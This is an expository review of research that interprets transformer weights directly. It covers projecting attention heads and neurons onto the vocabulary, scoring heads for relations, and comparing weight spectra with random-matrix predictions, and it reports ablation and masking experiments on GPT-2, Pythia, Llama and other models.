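Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended this kind of reading from small attention-only models to every weight matrix in GPT-2. Much of a transformer's work consists of inner products between a residual stream vector $x$ and a weight vector $y$, such as a neuron's row of $W_{\text{in}}$. If $E'$ is a right inverse of the embedding, so that $W_E E' = I$, then

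$$x^\top y = x^\top W_E E' y = (W_E^\top x) \cdot (E' y) .$$

In GPT-2, $W_E^\top x$ is the list of token scores for $x$. The inner product of $x$ and the weight vector $y$ therefore equals the inner product of two lists of token scores, $W_E^\top x$ for $x$ and $E'y$ for $y$.

This identity is exact, but the lists that people read are approximate. Dar and colleagues ignore biases and layer normalisation, and they replace $E'$ with the transpose $W_E^\top$. They use the transpose because a reader sees only the top few dozen tokens of a list, and an exact inverse works only with all 50,000. In one test, they kept the 1,000 largest entries of each list and compared the inner products of the shortened lists with the true ones. For random vectors, the cosine similarity between the two sets of inner products was 0.83 with the transpose and 0.10 with the standard exact inverse. With much longer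 lists, the exact inverse did better.

With this substitution, Dar and colleagues read each neuron's input and output directions as token lists, and each head's QK and OV matrices as token-by-token tables. They also split each head into 64 smaller pairs, one for each of its internal dimensions. These pairs are not unique, because an invertible change to $W_V$ that is undone in $W_O$ gives different pairs but leaves the head's output the same.

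The tables for GPT-2 medium contained recognisable patterns. In one head, the strongest entries linked prepositions to nouns, such as "on" to "behalf" and "under" to "regime". Another head linked a word's first letter to its last piece, such as "G" to "vernment". Dar and colleagues picked these heads by hand from the model's 384. For about 5% of neurons, the top 100 input-side tokens and the top 100 output-side tokens overlapped by at least 15%.

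They then ran the model on 60 film reviews to check whether the lists were related to its activations. The top tokens of a layer's most active weight vectors matched the residual stream after that layer better than they matched a random residual stream vector.

Dar and colleagues also fine-tuned the top three layers of the smallest GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, then projected the weight changes onto the vocabulary. Many of the changes gave words such as "amazing", "masterpiece" and "incompetence", but only in the matrices that read from the residual stream. Changes in the matrices that write to it gave no such words, which the researchers found curious. One possible reason is that the fine-tuned model's output goes to a classifier instead of the unembedding, so its top layers no longer need to write in directions that stand for words.

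### Comparing models through a shared vocabulary

Two models that start from different random weights end up with unrelated axes in their residual streams, so comparing their weights entry by entry is meaningless. If the models share a vocabulary, an analyst can compare their token lists instead. Dar and colleagues did this with copies of BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words. They correlated the projected weight vectors of two copies, averaged the absolute correlations for each pair of layers, and searched for the one-to-one matching of layers with the highest total. Most layers matched the layer at the same depth in the other copy. Without the projection, the matching looked random.

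The result suggests that layers at the same depth deal with similar words, but it could have a less interesting explanation. Every layer's lists might contain one broad contrast, such as common against rare words, that grows stronger with depth in both copies. Pairing layers in order of that contrast's strength, and therefore in order of depth, would then give the highest total even if the layers had nothing else in common. Repeating the comparison after removing any such contrast would show how much of the match remains.

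Dar and colleagues also tried to connect two different models without training the connection. They ran GPT-2 medium on film reviews up to a chosen layer, converted its residual stream to token scores, and then converted those scores into the coordinates of the smallest GPT-2. They fed the result to the smaller model's last three layers, which were already trained to classify reviews. Three of 11 attempts with different random seeds reached about 70% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, but only when the vectors came from the top layers of GPT-2 medium.

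### Scoring a head for a known relation

In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva turned the OV table into a systematic survey called MAPS. They asked how strongly each head in a model implements a given relation, such as the one between a country and its capital. They collected a set $D$ of word pairs $(s, t)$ for each relation, such as (France, Paris), and computed

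$$\phi = \frac{1}{\lvert D \rvert} \sum_{(s,t) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\, t \text{ is among the top } k \text{ tokens in column } s \text{ of } W_U W_{OV} W_E \,\big] ,$$

which is the share of pairs for which the head strongly promotes the right answer. To find heads that suppress the answer, they flipped the sign of the table.

Dar and colleagues looked for the largest entries in the whole table. Tokens with long embedding vectors can dominate those entries, and the entries may all come from only a few source tokens. Ranking entries separately for each source token avoids both problems.

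Elhelo and Geva tested 20 relations of four kinds: spelling and copying, factual knowledge, grammar and word meaning, and translation. They used six models: GPT-2 xl, Phi-2, Pythia 6.9B and 12B, and Llama-3.1 8B and 70B. For most relations $k$ was 10, or 25 for the Llama models, whose larger vocabulary has more versions of each word. For copying, $k$ was 1, or 3 for the Llama models.

A head counts as implementing a relation if $\phi$ is at least 15%. This threshold is lenient, since a Llama head needs only 7 of 45 capitals in its top 25. But random matrices with the same average and spread as each layer's OV matrices almost never reached it. In five of the models, none did. In GPT-2 xl, five random matrices reached the threshold, compared with 250 of the 1,200 trained heads.

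Most of the heads that passed were in the middle and upper layers. In GPT-2 xl, 38% of them implemented relations of more than one kind, compared with 11% in Llama-3.1 70B. Between 20% and 36% of the heads that passed suppressed the answers to at least one relation.

### Checking the scores against running models

Elhelo and Geva then ran the models on prompts such as "This is a document about England", with each head made to attend only to "England". They projected each head's output onto the vocabulary and checked whether "London" was among the top tokens. Across the heads of Llama-3.1 8B, this score correlated with the score computed from the weights at 0.95 for copying names and 0.85 for capitals, but only 0.44 for matching a job to its workplace. Most heads have nothing to do with any particular relation, so a few strong heads can produce a high correlation.

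When the heads attended normally, the correlation for capitals stayed at 0.85, while the one for a word's last letter fell from 0.67 to 0.36. The drop was often larger in other models. In GPT-2 xl, the correlation for copying names fell from 0.97 to 0.70. One head in the smallest GPT-2 shows why. It copies the names it attends to, but how much it attends to them depends on the context. Its weights give it a score of 0.88 for copying names, but its measured score was 0.23 on the document prompt and 0.92 on a prompt that listed names being repeated.

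The survey also found heads that earlier work had missed. Experiments on GPT-2 had identified three heads that copy names and two that suppress them in sentences like the one about John and Mary. MAPS classified all five correctly and found 21 more that copy names. The earlier work had listed six of these as backups, which take over when the main heads are removed. MAPS missed two other backups from that work, one that copies names and one that suppresses them.

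Elhelo and Geva set the outputs of the heads that scored highest for a relation to zero, then tested the model on questions that need that relation. They compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random heads.

| Relation and model | Heads removed | Accuracy before | After removing top-scoring heads | After removing random heads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Country to capital, Pythia 12B | 75 | 97% | 0% | 95% |
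| Country to capital, Llama-3.1 70B | 118 | 84% | 29% | 85% |
| Copying names, Pythia 12B | 150 | 100% | 24% | 100% |
| Copying names, Llama-3.1 70B | 205 | 99% | 5% | 100% |
| Adjective to comparative, Pythia 12B | 150 | 91% | 20% | 82% |
| Adjective to comparative, Llama-3.1 70B | 175 | 98% | 85% | 98% |
| Noun to pronoun, Pythia 12B | 105 | 88% | 46% | 86% |
| Noun to pronoun, Llama-3.1 70B | 154 | 98% | 98% | 98% |

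These results show that the scores usually pick out heads the model needs. They are weaker evidence for the 15% threshold, because the experiments also removed many heads below it. In Pythia 12B, only 31 heads passed the threshold for capitals, but Elhelo and Geva removed 75. Removing the heads for one relation sometimes also harmed others. In Pythia 12B, removing the heads for comparatives lowered accuracy on other relations from 92% to 63%, although removing those for capitals left it unchanged. In Llama-3.1 70B, removing the heads that map nouns to pronouns had no effect on that task, so other parts of the model can evidently do it without them.

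### Finding relations that nobody listed

A predefined list of relations misses whatever its makers did not think of. To look for unknown operations, Elhelo and Geva first find the tokens that a head responds to most strongly, relative to the length of their embeddings:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{OV}\, e_t \rVert}{\lVert e_t \rVert} .$$

They take the top 30 tokens, list the five tokens that the head promotes most for each, and ask GPT-4o to describe any pattern.

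In Pythia 6.9B, one head maps units of time to longer ones, such as "week" to "month" and "month" to "year". Another maps historical figures to dates, such as "Roosevelt" to 1943 and 1941, and "Napoleon" to 1800. A head in GPT-2 xl maps "Jedi" to "lightsaber" and "Klingon" to "starship".

GPT-4o reported a pattern for 62% of the 2,224 heads in these two models. Five graduate students checked 272 heads and agreed in 80% of cases with GPT-4o about whether there was a pattern. In 87% of the disagreements, GPT-4o had described a pattern that the students could not see. If this sample is representative, GPT-4o reported patterns that weren't there for about 17% of all heads and missed very few, so the true share with a visible pattern is closer to 47%. GPT-3 also tended to report themes that weren't there when Millidge and Black used it to label singular vectors.

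### Comparing what a neuron reads and writes

An analyst can also compare the direction a neuron reads with the direction it writes, without translating either into words. If the directions are similar, the neuron strengthens the feature it detects. If they are opposite, it removes that feature, and if they are unrelated, it probably turns one feature into another. This comparison only requires the residual stream to use the same coordinates just before and just after the layer, which is guaranteed because the layer adds its output to the stream.

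Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, applied the idea to 12 recent language models. Their neurons are *gated*, which means that they read two directions and multiply the results:

$$\text{output} = \text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x)\; w_{\text{out}} ,$$

where Swish is a smooth version of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for small negative inputs. Flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves the output unchanged, so the sign of the cosine between $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ means nothing on its own.

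They sorted neurons into six classes and treated a cosine as nonzero if its absolute value was above 0.5. The counts below are for OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Class | Cosine of $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ | Size of cosine of $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ | Neurons | Share |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Enrichment | positive | large | 260 | 0.1% |
| Conditional enrichment | positive | near zero | 122,347 | 34.7% |
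| Depletion | negative | large | 847 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | negative | near zero | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | near zero | large | 23,942 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | near zero | near zero | 192,377 | 54.6% |

A conditional enrichment neuron strengthens the direction $w_{\text{in}}$ only when it also detects the direction $w_{\text{gate}}$. For example, it might strengthen the prediction "review" only where the model predicts a verb. A proportional change neuron adds or subtracts the direction its gate detects, by an amount that depends on $w_{\text{in}}$.

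Two random directions in OLMo-7B's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so chance cannot explain so many large cosines. But a cosine of 0.5 leaves three quarters of the squared length of $w_{\text{out}}$ outside the direction the neuron reads, so most of these neurons also write something new. Gerstner and Schütze chose the word "enrichment" partly for this reason. A neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin" could be an enrichment neuron.

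A cosine near zero doesn't prove that two directions have unrelated meanings, either. The vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are perpendicular, but both have a cosine of 0.71 with $(1,1)$. If $(1,1)$ stands for a word, a neuron with $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ as its gate and input directions checks for that word twice. Gerstner and Schütze found several neurons that appear to do this. One with nearly perpendicular reading directions uses both to detect a context that calls for a word like "here" or "therein", and promotes "there". Its cosines place it in the orthogonal output class, although what it reads is clearly related to what it writes.

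In all 12 models, the median cosine between $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ was positive in the early-middle layers and negative in the last layers. Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the earlier neurons add facts related to a word, while those in the last layers remove information that the next prediction does not need. They left the ablations that would test this to future work. They note that earlier researchers found the opposite order in GPT-2, which has no gates, so the pattern may not apply to all transformers.

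In one of their examples, the nonlinearity reverses a neuron's effect. A depletion neuron in OLMo-7B's last layer has $w_{\text{in}}$ pointing roughly towards "again", while its gate and output directions point away from it. When "again" is weakly present, the gate's input is slightly negative, so Swish is slightly negative too. Since $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$ is positive, the neuron subtracts $w_{\text{out}}$, which strengthens "again". From the cosines alone, an analyst would expect the neuron to weaken it.

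Neurons also depend on directions that would not stand out in a list of words. *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction* (2026) studies the average direction that the residual stream carries at every position. Removing it before layer 10 raised the share of neuron activations above 0.5 by about 8 percentage points, so it had been keeping some neurons off. Moving the same amount of signal to a random direction had almost the same effect as removing it. Two neurons could respond to the same words but need different signal strengths to activate, because the average direction affects them differently.

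### Labelling features from a trained replacement

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a single label for such a neuron is misleading. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) therefore apply their method, WeightLens, to the features of transcoders. A transcoder is trained to imitate an MLP layer using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. It learns from the model's activations on text, so its features already depend on data before WeightLens reads any weights.

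For each feature, the method multiplies the direction that the feature reads by the embedding and keeps tokens whose scores are at least four standard deviations from the average as candidates. It then adds the tokens of any feature in an earlier layer that writes strongly in that direction. Finally, the method runs the model on each candidate token and keeps only those that activate the feature. It can also add the tokens that the feature promotes in the output, but it cannot check these.

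WeightLens labels features without a text collection or a language model to write the labels, although its last step does run the model being studied. Labels passed this step for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. On about 250 features per layer, its labels did as well as or better than labels from large text collections on how clearly they guided a language model to write text that activates the feature, and on whether such text activated it more than random text did. They did worse on purity, which measures whether the feature also responds to text that does not fit the label.

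This difference follows from the method. Running a token on its own shows that the token is enough to activate the feature, but not what else would. The good results therefore apply to features that respond to particular tokens whatever the context. Such features were common in early layers and rarer in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama. In the middle layer of Gemma that was hardest to label, most features depended on very specific contexts. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that labels based on activations were also poor for the features WeightLens could not label.

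### Where layers share the vocabulary's coordinates

A small example shows how the shared-coordinates assumption can fail. Let the tokens A and B have the embeddings $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the same unembedding vectors. An early head writes $(0,1)$, so according to its OV table it promotes B. Suppose a later layer responds to that direction by adding $(2,-1)$. The residual stream then ends at $(2,0)$, and the model predicts A. The later layer has used $(0,1)$ as an internal signal, so the head ends up promoting A instead of B.

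Much of the evidence is consistent with early layers writing such signals. Manvi and Tajreen found almost no correlation between the word lists of early MLP directions in Gemma-2-2B and their effects on the output. Elhelo and Geva found patterns in only 20–60% of heads in early layers, compared with 60–96% in middle and upper layers, and human checkers found the early patterns less natural. The connection between two GPT-2 models worked only from the top layers.

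Yet WeightLens labels many early features successfully by comparing what they read with the *input* embedding. The residual stream starts as an embedding, so an early layer receives vectors close to the ones in that matrix. The layer doesn't need to write in the directions of the output vocabulary, because only the end of the model has to use them. GPT-2 uses the same matrix for the input embedding and the unembedding, which hides the difference, but OLMo-7B has separate matrices. Gerstner and Schütze looked at some of OLMo-7B's layer 4 neurons and found that the input embedding often gave clearer words. For a neuron that activates on "Ireland", the word was among the top tokens for all three weight vectors when they used the input embedding, but two of the three were harder to interpret when they used the unembedding. These were quick checks on neurons that already looked interesting, so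 they don't establish how common the pattern is.

The OV table therefore accurately describes what an early head reads, but not the later effects of its output. For a late head, it describes the output well, but the vectors the head reads may differ greatly from the original embeddings.

Elhelo and Geva follow Gould and colleagues (2024) in passing each embedding through the first block's layer normalisation and MLP layer before multiplying it by the OV matrix. The result is closer than the raw embedding to what later heads receive. This step runs a small part of the model on every token in the vocabulary, but needs no text. Elhelo and Geva used it for all their models except Llama-3.1 70B, where the results were better without it.

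On the writing side, an analyst can apply the model's final layer normalisation to the head's output before the unembedding. This can change the order of a source token's scores, because standard layer normalisation subtracts the vector's average, rescales each entry by a learned amount and adds a learned offset. It also divides by the standard deviation, but that scales all the scores by the same factor and so doesn't affect their order. Applying the normalisation doesn't account for what the layers in between do to the head's output. For that, Elhelo and Geva suggest learning a linear map from early layers to later ones, or inserting early activations into another run of the model, both of which require data.

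## Comparing trained weights with random matrices

Analysts can read a component as words only where the layer shares the vocabulary's coordinates. They can compare singular values in any coordinates, because rotating the residual stream changes the singular vectors in that space but not the singular values. They can therefore ask which of a trained matrix's singular values could have come from a matrix of random numbers, without interpreting the vectors.

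Training starts from a random matrix, so a spectrum that still looks random afterwards is no evidence that training changed anything. Millidge and Black had to generate Gaussian matrices as a control for their word lists. For singular values, the distribution expected from a large random matrix can be calculated directly, using a law that Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur published in 1967.

### The range that chance allows

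Take an $m \times n$ matrix with $n \ge m$, whose entries are independent with mean zero and standard deviation $s$. When the matrix is large, its singular values lie almost entirely between

$$\sigma_- = s(\sqrt n - \sqrt m) \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma_+ = s(\sqrt n + \sqrt m),$$

and within that range their density is

$$p(\sigma) = \frac{\sqrt{(\sigma_+^2 - \sigma^2)(\sigma^2 - \sigma_-^2)}}{\pi s^2 m\, \sigma} .$$

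The law is exact only for infinitely large matrices, but *Exploring Low Rank Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) notes that the error for finite ones is small.

An MLP matrix in BERT or the smallest GPT-2 is 768 by 3,072. With $s = 0.02$, a common starting value, the square roots are about 27.7 and 55.4, so the singular values should lie between 0.55 and 1.66. At this size, the largest usually falls within about 0.01 of the upper edge. Since the largest singular value of a random matrix of this shape is about three times the smallest, a downward-sloping spectrum is not evidence of learning.

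In this matrix, a singular value of 2.4 would mean that something had strengthened a direction well beyond chance, and a value of 0.3 would mean that something had weakened one. Only non-square matrices can have singular values below the random range, because in a square matrix that range starts at zero.

A singular value inside the range is harder to interpret. Suppose training adds a single component of strength $\theta$ to an otherwise random matrix. It produces a singular value beyond the upper edge only if $\theta > s(mn)^{1/4}$, which is about 0.78 here, so a component of strength 0.7 would not be detected this way. A component of strength 1 gives a singular value of about 1.71, just outside the range, but the corresponding singular vectors have cosines of only about 0.69 and 0.53 with the two directions that training added. A singular value just outside the range can therefore result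 from training even when its singular vectors are mostly noise, which is a reason to be cautious about reading those vectors as words.

### Departures at both ends

Thamm, Staats and Rosenow argued in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) that most of a trained network's weights remain random and that the learned information is in a few large singular values. They revised this view for transformers in *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024), which compared the weights of BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B with the Marchenko–Pastur law and found departures among the smallest singular values too.

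The pattern depended on the type of matrix. The table gives the results for the block at index 10 in two of the models. Each attention matrix covers all the heads in its layer, so a departure from the random-matrix pattern doesn't show which head it comes from.

| Matrix | Pythia-410M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query | large end | large end |
| Key and value | large end | both ends |
| Attention output | none | none |
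| MLP, into the hidden layer | both ends | both ends |
| MLP, out of the hidden layer | both ends | none at the small end |

Llama's key and value matrices can depart from the law at the small end of the spectrum because they aren't square. They are 1,024 by 4,096 because groups of query heads share keys and values. In all three models, query matrices departed from the law more than attention output matrices did. Pythia's later blocks had many more large outliers than its early ones.

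Training changes the size of the weights, so $s$ is unknown for a trained matrix and has to be estimated. Staats and colleagues calculated it from each matrix's own entries, partly because regularisation, which pulls weights towards zero, had shrunk some of Llama's matrices. But those entries also reflect whatever the matrix has learned. If a few large components held a third of the total squared size, the estimate of $s$ would be about 22% too high for the random remainder. In the 768-by-3,072 example, this would raise the lower edge from 0.55 to 0.68, and ordinary random singular values between those two numbers would look like departures from randomness.

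Their next test helps with this problem and is the first step that needs data. They ran the models on text from WikiText or BookCorpus and recorded the activations entering each matrix. They then computed a covariance matrix from these activations. Its eigenvectors are the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary independently. For each direction $v_k$ that the weight matrix reads, they took its highest cosine with any of these eigenvectors.

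In BERT's block 10, the matrix into the MLP's hidden layer had cosines above 0.5 at both ends of its spectrum and much lower ones in between. For random directions in 768 dimensions, the highest cosine would be about 0.12. A poor estimate of $s$ could mislabel random values as outliers, but it wouldn't explain why their directions match the data. The measure ignores how much the activations vary along the matching eigenvector, so the cosine may also be high for a direction in which they barely vary.

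Pythia's developers released copies of the model from throughout its training, so Staats and colleagues could see when the matches appeared. After 1,000 updates, directions with large singular values already matched the activations in every type of matrix, though this match later disappeared in the attention output matrix. In the MLP matrices, directions with small singular values matched the activations only late in training.

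### What happened when researchers removed singular values

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, the researchers then split each matrix's singular values into tenths by size, deleted one tenth from every matrix of a given type in Pythia, and measured the rise in *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Deleting the largest tenth did the most damage for every matrix type. For query, key and value matrices, deleting smaller values did steadily less damage. For the two MLP matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting tenths from the middle. The version published at NeurIPS in 2025 also compares removing values that depart from the random-matrix law with removing values that fit it, and the former raised perplexity far more.

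In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on larger models. They deleted either all the singular values above a threshold or an equal number chosen at random from below it. The table shows accuracy on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible ending to a passage, and on MMLU, a set of exam questions. Random guessing scores 25% on both.

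| Model and matrices | Deleted | Number | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mistral-7B, all attention matrices | above threshold | 112,458 | 81.4% → 25.6% | 62.7% → 26.9% |
| LLaMA-2-7B, all attention matrices | below threshold | 186,273 | 76.0% → 71.0% | 45.8% → 32.9% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, attention output | below threshold | 47,676 | 82.1% → 78.9% | 66.0% → 60.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, value | below threshold | 7,013 | 82.1% → 64.9% | 66.0% → 25.4% |

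The threshold is too low to separate learning from noise. Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise from the median singular value, and for a square random matrix their formula would count nearly a third of the singular values as outliers, or about 240 out of 768. They found an average of 275 outliers in BERT's query matrices. The first row of the table therefore shows mainly that Mistral needs the strongest third or so of its attention weights, which is unsurprising even without random matrix theory.

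The last row is more informative. Deleting about a quarter of the below-threshold components of LLaMA-3's value matrices reduced MMLU accuracy to chance level, while deleting more than half of those in the attention output matrices lowered it by 5.4 points. This agrees with the earlier finding that the smallest singular values depart from the law in Llama's value matrices but not in its attention output matrices. But Dewage and colleagues set no lower threshold, so their random selection mixed unusually small singular values with ordinary ones. The deletion from the value matrices also removed about twice the share of the matrices' squared size, which may explain part of the difference.

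### Why a weak component can matter

When an analyst deletes the component $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$, the average squared change in the matrix's output is

$$\sigma_i^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[(v_i^\top x)^2\big] .$$

Deleting a component changes the output by its singular value, which comes from the weights, multiplied by the size of the input along its direction, which depends on the data. If typical inputs have size 6 along a direction with singular value 0.4, the output changes by 2.4. If they have size 0.5 along a direction with singular value 1.5, it changes by only 0.75, although the second singular value is nearly four times as large. Training could also lower a singular value to keep a direction with large activations from swamping the others, in which case the small value is part of what the network learned. Staats and colleagues argue similarly that every singular value of a non-square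 matrix starts well above zero, so reducing one changes the balance between directions.

Keeping only the largest singular values gives the closest low-rank copy of the weights, but the copy may not preserve the layer's behaviour. This matters for compression, where engineers delete weak components to save memory, and for interpretation. Millidge and Black labelled only the strongest 30 or 40 directions of each MLP matrix, so they did not examine those with the smallest singular values. Ahmad and colleagues learn from examples which directions a task needs, rather than ranking them by singular value alone.

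Deleting weak components sometimes helps, however. *Compress to Impress* (2025) builds on LASER, a method that raises accuracy on some tasks by deleting the weaker components of a few carefully chosen matrices. LASER finds those matrices by running a large dataset for each candidate, whereas *Compress to Impress* uses the gradients of the singular values on 100 examples. Both need data to decide where to cut. (*Shortcuts in the Tail* cuts the weak components of the change made by fine-tuning, which reduced models' reliance on misleading cues at a cost of under two points of accuracy.)

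Staats and colleagues try to reconcile such gains with reports that small singular values are essential. They fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset. Deleting the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning did not clearly change the final accuracy, but deleting it afterwards reduced accuracy sharply. In the published version, the smallest tenth could be the third most influential tenth after fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning relies on small singular values, and suggest that compressing an aligned model might erase its alignment.

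The result has a simpler explanation that the experiment doesn't rule out. During fine-tuning, a model can learn to do without components that were removed beforehand, but it has no chance to adapt if they are removed afterwards. The result is a good reason to retest a model after compressing it, but it doesn't show where the model stores what it learned in fine-tuning. BERT's answers to yes-or-no questions are also weak evidence about alignment.

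### Random-looking weights that a network needs

A departure from the law suggests that training shaped part of a matrix, but it does not show what that part does. A large singular value in a query matrix might belong to a direction for names, for punctuation, or for something every token shares. Finding out which requires reading the vectors or running the model. Regularisation can also change a spectrum, so a departure may not reflect anything about the training text.

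A matrix can agree with the law and still be necessary to the network. Staats and colleagues trained two small image classifiers, one of them with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values. The network with frozen layers reached 46% accuracy, and the fully trained one reached 53.5%. They then deleted components that made up 80% of the sum of the singular values in those two layers. The fully trained network still reached 50%, but the one with frozen layers fell to chance, because its later layers had learned to use those particular random values.

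Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) found an even clearer case in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*. They trained 100 six-layer networks to recognise handwritten digits, then replaced one layer at a time. Resetting the fourth layer to its starting values lowered accuracy by an average of 1.4 percentage points. Replacing it with fresh random numbers from the same distribution lowered accuracy by 87 points. Because both replacements are random matrices drawn from the same distribution, no statistic of the layer's spectrum could reliably distinguish them. The accuracy differs because of how the layer's weights fit the rest of the network.

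### Predicting a model's quality from its spectra

Researchers have also tried to judge whole networks by their spectra. Martin and Mahoney began this work with *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They noticed that the spectra of well-trained networks often have *heavy tails*, in which large values become rarer only gradually instead of stopping at an edge. If $\lambda = \sigma^2$, they describe the tail by a power law,

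$$\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha},$$

where a smaller $\alpha$ means a heavier tail. In *Traditional and Heavy-Tailed Self Regularization in Neural Network Models* (2019), they reduced the number of images that a small classifier saw per update from 500 to 2. Its spectra changed gradually from random-looking to heavy-tailed, and its accuracy rose. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) extended the idea to predicting which published networks would be more accurate, without using any test data. The usual rule is that $\alpha$ should lie between 2 and 6 for most layers.

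Mason-Williams and colleagues tested this rule. In their trained digit networks, the average $\alpha$ of every layer was between 2 and 6. But resetting a layer to its starting values often moved its $\alpha$ far outside this range while accuracy hardly changed. Some layers given new random weights had an $\alpha$ within the range even though the network's accuracy had fallen to chance. When they randomised single layers of GPT-2, the rank correlation between $\alpha$ and performance was −0.04. Networks forced to keep $\alpha$ between 18 and 20 throughout training did about as well as networks held between 2 and 6.

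They also argue against measures based on the size of the weights. In a network that computes $W_2\,\text{ReLU}(W_1 x)$, multiplying $W_1$ by 10 and dividing $W_2$ by 10 leaves every output unchanged but multiplies every singular value of $W_1$ by 10. This rescaling doesn't change the exponent $\alpha$, which depends only on the shape of the spectrum.

These experiments show that a good $\alpha$ is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good network. They are less damaging to the claim that $\alpha$ follows quality among networks trained in the usual way, since ordinary training never produces a network with one layer reset. Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, a group that includes Mahoney, defend a claim of this narrower kind with a different measure. They use only the final layer and, apart from a constant, compute

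$$\frac12 \log \frac{\text{arithmetic mean of the } \sigma_i^2}{\text{geometric mean of the } \sigma_i^2} ,$$

which is lowest when all the singular values are equal. A few very small ones can raise it a great deal, because they pull down the geometric mean.

Models with lower values tended to be more accurate. The rank correlation was −0.71 across a large set of image classifiers, −0.66 across six Pythia models and −0.77 across six Qwen3.5 models. The results from six models are weak evidence, because chance alone would produce a correlation of at least 0.77 in size about one time in ten. Within a family, the number of parameters would probably predict accuracy at least as well.

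The measure failed for vision transformers and for networks trained with dropout (randomly switching off neurons) before the final layer. Wilson and colleagues also used a version with an adjustable constant to track test error during the training of single models, and found correlations above 0.9. However, they set the constant using the point in training where test error was lowest. When they chose it separately at each point without that information, the correlations were poor for the image models.

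## Testing components by removing or changing them

Deleting a tenth of a matrix's singular values shows that some of them matter, but not which ones or for what. Researchers get a more specific answer by changing one component, or a small chosen set, while the model does a particular task. They compute the components from the weights alone and use data only afterwards, to test whether the model uses them. The choice of text can still affect which components a study reports, because the best few out of thousands will always seem to fit the examples used to choose them. Careful researchers therefore choose components using one set of examples and measure their effects on another.

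In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) test a set of components in two ways. In a *keep* run, they replace the activity of every component outside the set. If the model still does the task, the set is sufficient. In an *ablation* run, they replace only the activity of the set. If the model fails, the set is necessary. A set can be sufficient without being necessary if the model can also do the task using other components.

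The result also depends on the replacement. A component reads the number $a = v^\top x$ from its input and writes $\sigma a\, u$. Putting a reference value $r$ in place of $a$ changes the matrix's output by an average squared amount of

$$\sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[(a - r)^2\big] .$$

Setting $r = 0$ removes the component completely. Setting $r$ to the average of $a$ keeps the constant part of $a$ and removes only its variation. Taking $r$ from another prompt tests only what differs between the two prompts. A component that writes the same large vector for every input therefore makes a big difference in the first case and none in the other two.

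### Learning which directions a task needs

Ahmad and colleagues applied this design to every attention head and MLP layer of the smallest GPT-2. They first folded the constant offsets into the weights, which adds a row to each matrix. An SVD of these *augmented* matrices gave 64 directions for each head's QK matrix and 65 for its OV matrix, because the output offset adds one. Including the MLP matrices, the model has about 37,000 directions.

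Each direction gets a *mask* $m_k$ between 0 and 1. For OV and MLP matrices, the masked output is

$$\sum_k \sigma_k \big[\, m_k\, v_k^\top x + (1 - m_k)\, v_k^\top x' \,\big]\, u_k ,$$

where $x'$ is the activation from a corrupted prompt, a slightly altered version with a different right answer. A mask of zero therefore swaps in the activity from the corrupted prompt. In QK matrices the mask simply shrinks the direction, so zero deletes it. The MLP masks act on the two matrices separately, with the GELU still between them, so the test would notice a rotated hidden layer that looks unchanged from the residual stream.

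The weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts the masks to minimise

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p \,\Vert\, p_m\big) + \lambda \sum_k m_k .$$

The KL divergence measures how far the masked model's predictions $p_m$ are from the original predictions $p$, and is zero when the two are identical. The other term adds a penalty for every direction the masks keep.

Ahmad and colleagues trained masks for three tasks, using one or two thousand prompts for each, and tested them on other prompts. The first is the task about John and Mary. In the second, the model continues sentences such as "The treaty lasted from the year 1314 to the year 13", where any later year is right. In the third, it completes sentences such as "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with a pronoun.

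| Task | Directions removed | KL divergence | Accuracy, masked model | Accuracy, original | Exact match |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| John and Mary | 91.3% | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Later year | 95.2% | 0.23 | – | – | 0.33 |
| Pronoun | 96.8% | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.86 |

A direction counts as removed if its mask is below 0.01. The paper also gives higher figures, up to 99.5%, but those include directions whose singular values are zero anyway. The mask for John and Mary keeps about 3,200 directions, or roughly 270 per block. This is a small share of the model but far too many to read one by one.

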